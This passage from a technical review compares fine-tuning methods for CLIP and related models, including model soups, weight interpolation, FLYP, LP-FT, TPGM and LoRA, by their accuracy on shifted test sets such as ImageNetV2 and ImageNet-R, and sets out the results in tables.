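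Ordinary settings have the same problem. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model for 10 epochs with learning rates of 0.00003 and 0.000003, ImageNet accuracy differed by 0.3 points and accuracy under shift by as much as 8. A developer who tunes only on ImageNet can't see the difference under shift. Miller and colleagues' ResNets on CIFAR-10, by contrast, stayed on the line at every learning rate. A broadly pretrained model starts with robustness that fine-tuning can reduce, and the learning rate affects how much remains.

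The method needs a pretrained model that can already do the task. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) adapts it to ImageNet-pretrained models, which have no zero-shot head, by blending the linear-probed model with one that was linear-probed and then fine-tuned (LP-FT).

### Averaging many fine-tuned models

Developers often fine-tune a model many times with different settings and keep only the best version. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, instead average the weights of several versions. A uniform soup averages all of them, while a greedy soup averages a subset chosen without OOD data. To build a greedy soup, they start with the version that has the highest ID validation accuracy, try adding the others in descending order of accuracy, and keep each one only if it doesn't lower the soup's validation accuracy.

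They fine-tuned a small CLIP model on ImageNet 72 times, and the greedy soup kept five versions.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Average of all 72 models' outputs | 81.19% | 50.77% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Best single version | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Second-best single version | 79.89% | 43.87% |

The uniform soup has about the same ImageNet accuracy as the second-best version but is 7.6 points more accurate under shift. The second-best version may be unusually fragile, but the soup is also 3.6 points more accurate under shift than the best version, despite slightly lower ImageNet accuracy. The study doesn't report ρ. The greedy soup gains 2.9 points under shift, while a line with a slope of 1 would predict a gain of about one point from its higher ImageNet accuracy.

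Averaging the models' outputs works about as well, which seems to conflict with Abe and colleagues' finding that ensembles stay on the line. The results may differ because Abe and colleagues' networks were trained only on the task's own training set, while fine-tuned versions of CLIP share knowledge from pretraining. Each version may lose a different part of that knowledge in fine-tuning, so averaging could restore some of what a single version has lost. No one has tested this explanation.

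The gains shrink for stronger models. With a very large transformer pretrained on three billion images, the greedy soup raised ImageNet accuracy from 90.72% to 90.94% and average accuracy on the shifted test sets from 84.38% to 85.02%. The ImageNet gain alone would predict about half of the gain on the shifted sets. Still, the soup did slightly better than the 84.68% that Wortsman and colleagues got by picking the best single version separately for each test set.

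### Fine-tuning with the pretraining loss

Ordinary fine-tuning trains CLIP on new data and also changes its task from matching images with captions to classification. Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, keep the original task. Their method, FLYP, turns each label into a caption such as "a photo of a frog" and continues training both the image and text encoders with CLIP's contrastive loss. The fine-tuned model then classifies images the same way zero-shot CLIP does.

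They tuned every method only on ID validation data. All results are for the same CLIP model, with ID performance first and OOD performance second. The weight interpolation column uses the α with the best ID validation accuracy.

| Method | ImageNet and five shifts | The same, with weight interpolation | FMoW | iWildCam (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3, 58.7 | – | 20.4, 18.7 | 8.7, 11.0 |
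| Full fine-tuning | 81.4, 54.8 | 82.5, 61.3 | 68.5, 39.2 | 48.1, 35.0 |
| L2-SP (penalty for leaving the pretrained weights) | 81.6, 57.9 | 82.2, 58.9 | 68.6, 39.4 | 48.6, 35.3 |
| LP-FT | 81.8, 60.5 | 82.1, 61.8 | 68.4, 40.4 | 49.7, 34.7 |
| FLYP | 82.6, 60.2 | 82.9, 63.2 | 68.6, 41.3 | 52.2, 35.6 |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that FLYP consistently does better than the alternatives, which is nearly true for raw accuracy but less so for robustness. On ImageNet without interpolation, FLYP is 0.8 points more accurate than LP-FT on ID data but 0.3 points less accurate under shift, so LP-FT is further above any line on which accuracy under shift rises with ID accuracy. On iWildCam, FLYP beats full fine-tuning by 4.1 points on familiar cameras but by only 0.6 on new ones, less than its margin of error of 1.2. The case for FLYP is strongest on FMoW, where the three leading methods have almost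 the same ID accuracy and FLYP is 2.1 points ahead of full fine-tuning in the worst region, with a margin of error just under a point for each.

Interpolation can have no effect when α is chosen by ID validation score. The best α by that score was 1 for full fine-tuning on iWildCam and for the baseline methods on FMoW, so interpolation changed nothing. A fixed α of 0.5 had helped a larger CLIP model on both data sets, but ID validation would not select it in these cases.

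It is unclear why FLYP works. Replacing its contrastive loss with the usual classification loss, while still updating both encoders, lowered ID performance by 2 points and OOD performance by 0.6 points on iWildCam. Freezing the text encoder lowered ID performance by 2.5 points and OOD performance by 1.3. The contrastive loss treats an image and the caption of another image in the same class as a mismatch, but correcting this apparent flaw lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on a tumour-detection task.

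### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies still find that ordinary fine-tuning reduces robustness, and newer methods haven't clearly outperformed weight interpolation. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) compares several methods on a mid-sized CLIP model. TPGM limits how far the weights move from their pretrained values, and TeCoA fine-tunes on adversarial images. The values of ρ again use the baseline of Andreassen and colleagues.

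| Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ρ on ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | Sketches | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.4% | 61.9% | +6.4 | 77.6% | 48.3% | 50.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 70.6% | +0.2 | 65.6% | 45.1% | 36.6% |
| WiSE-FT | 82.5% | 73.1% | +1.2 | 75.1% | 51.6% | 47.6% |
| FLYP | 82.6% | 73.0% | +0.9 | 71.4% | 49.6% | 48.1% |
| TPGM | 82.9% | 73.5% | +1.1 | 72.8% | 50.2% | 48.5% |
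| TeCoA | 66.8% | 52.3% | −1.6 | 57.2% | 32.1% | 8.5% |

On ImageNetV2, the three robust methods keep about one of the original 6.4 points of robustness, which is no more than BN-Inception has without any robustness intervention. They keep much more on ImageNet-R, where WiSE-FT scores 3.7 points higher than FLYP at nearly the same ImageNet accuracy. But none of the fine-tuned models matches zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-A.

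TeCoA is the clear failure on natural shifts. It is less accurate than zero-shot CLIP on every unaltered test set, although it classifies 31% of adversarially altered ImageNet images correctly, against 0% for all the others. A different paper also titled *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports that using CLIP's contrastive loss in adversarial fine-tuning improves robustness to attacks across data sets and domain shifts. Because these attacks are a synthetic shift, the result is little evidence about ρ on natural ones.

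*Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that, with existing methods, training CLIP for longer improves its fit to the ID data but gradually makes it worse on shifted data. The paper proposes a loss meant to prevent this. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead tries to preserve the relative positions of the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent images and captions.

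The fine-tuning objective also seems to matter in robotics. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) compares several on simulated tasks with altered camera angles, lighting, backgrounds and sensor noise. Success rates fell by 12.5 points for its method, DILL, and by 37.6 and 52.3 points for two other models that did better on the unaltered tasks. Because those are different models, a more informative comparison is with DILL's own base model, trained on the same augmented images with the usual objective of imitating demonstrations. It did worse than DILL on all four kinds of change. However, these shifts are synthetic, and one of the other two models did better than DILL on backgrounds and lighting.

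*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies weight interpolation to language models fine-tuned on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Later checkpoints were better at solving a problem on the first attempt but produced less varied answers. Interpolating between early and late weights made it more likely that at least one of several attempts was right. The paper shows a gain in variety on mathematics tests but does not measure accuracy under shift at equal ID accuracy.

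Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) is a common way to adapt large language models. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and learns a correction PQ, where P and Q are thin matrices, so the layer uses W + PQ. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix and a rank of 8, that means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) lists uses of LoRA with CLIP and with DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. The fact that LoRA has been used with these models doesn't show whether it preserves ρ. Testing that would require comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning at equal ID accuracy. Training only the last layer is stricter in one respect, because it leaves every feature unchanged, but it still doesn't prevent the loss of ρ on ImageNetV2. So training few weights is probably not enough by itself to preserve ρ.

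### Without a broadly pretrained start

None of these fine-tuning methods has been shown to produce useful effective robustness in a model that didn't already have it from pretraining. Andreassen and colleagues trained six architectures from random weights on CIFAR-10, and none had a significant ρ at any stage. Training on only the hardest images did raise ρ for a randomly initialized ResNet-18, but it lowered ID accuracy and did not give a positive τ.

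Models trained from scratch can't use weight averaging across separate runs, because networks that start from different random weights can't be blended. Averaging also seems to help less when the pretraining data is narrower. The greedy soup improved ImageNet accuracy less for a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a labelled collection much narrower than CLIP's web data, than it did for CLIP. LP-FT did work well with features learned from unlabelled ImageNet images, but its large gain on STL-10 was on test images that also come from ImageNet. The gains that DeepAugment and patch-based first layers made on renditions needed no extra data, but they come from how a model is first trained, not how it is fine-tuned.
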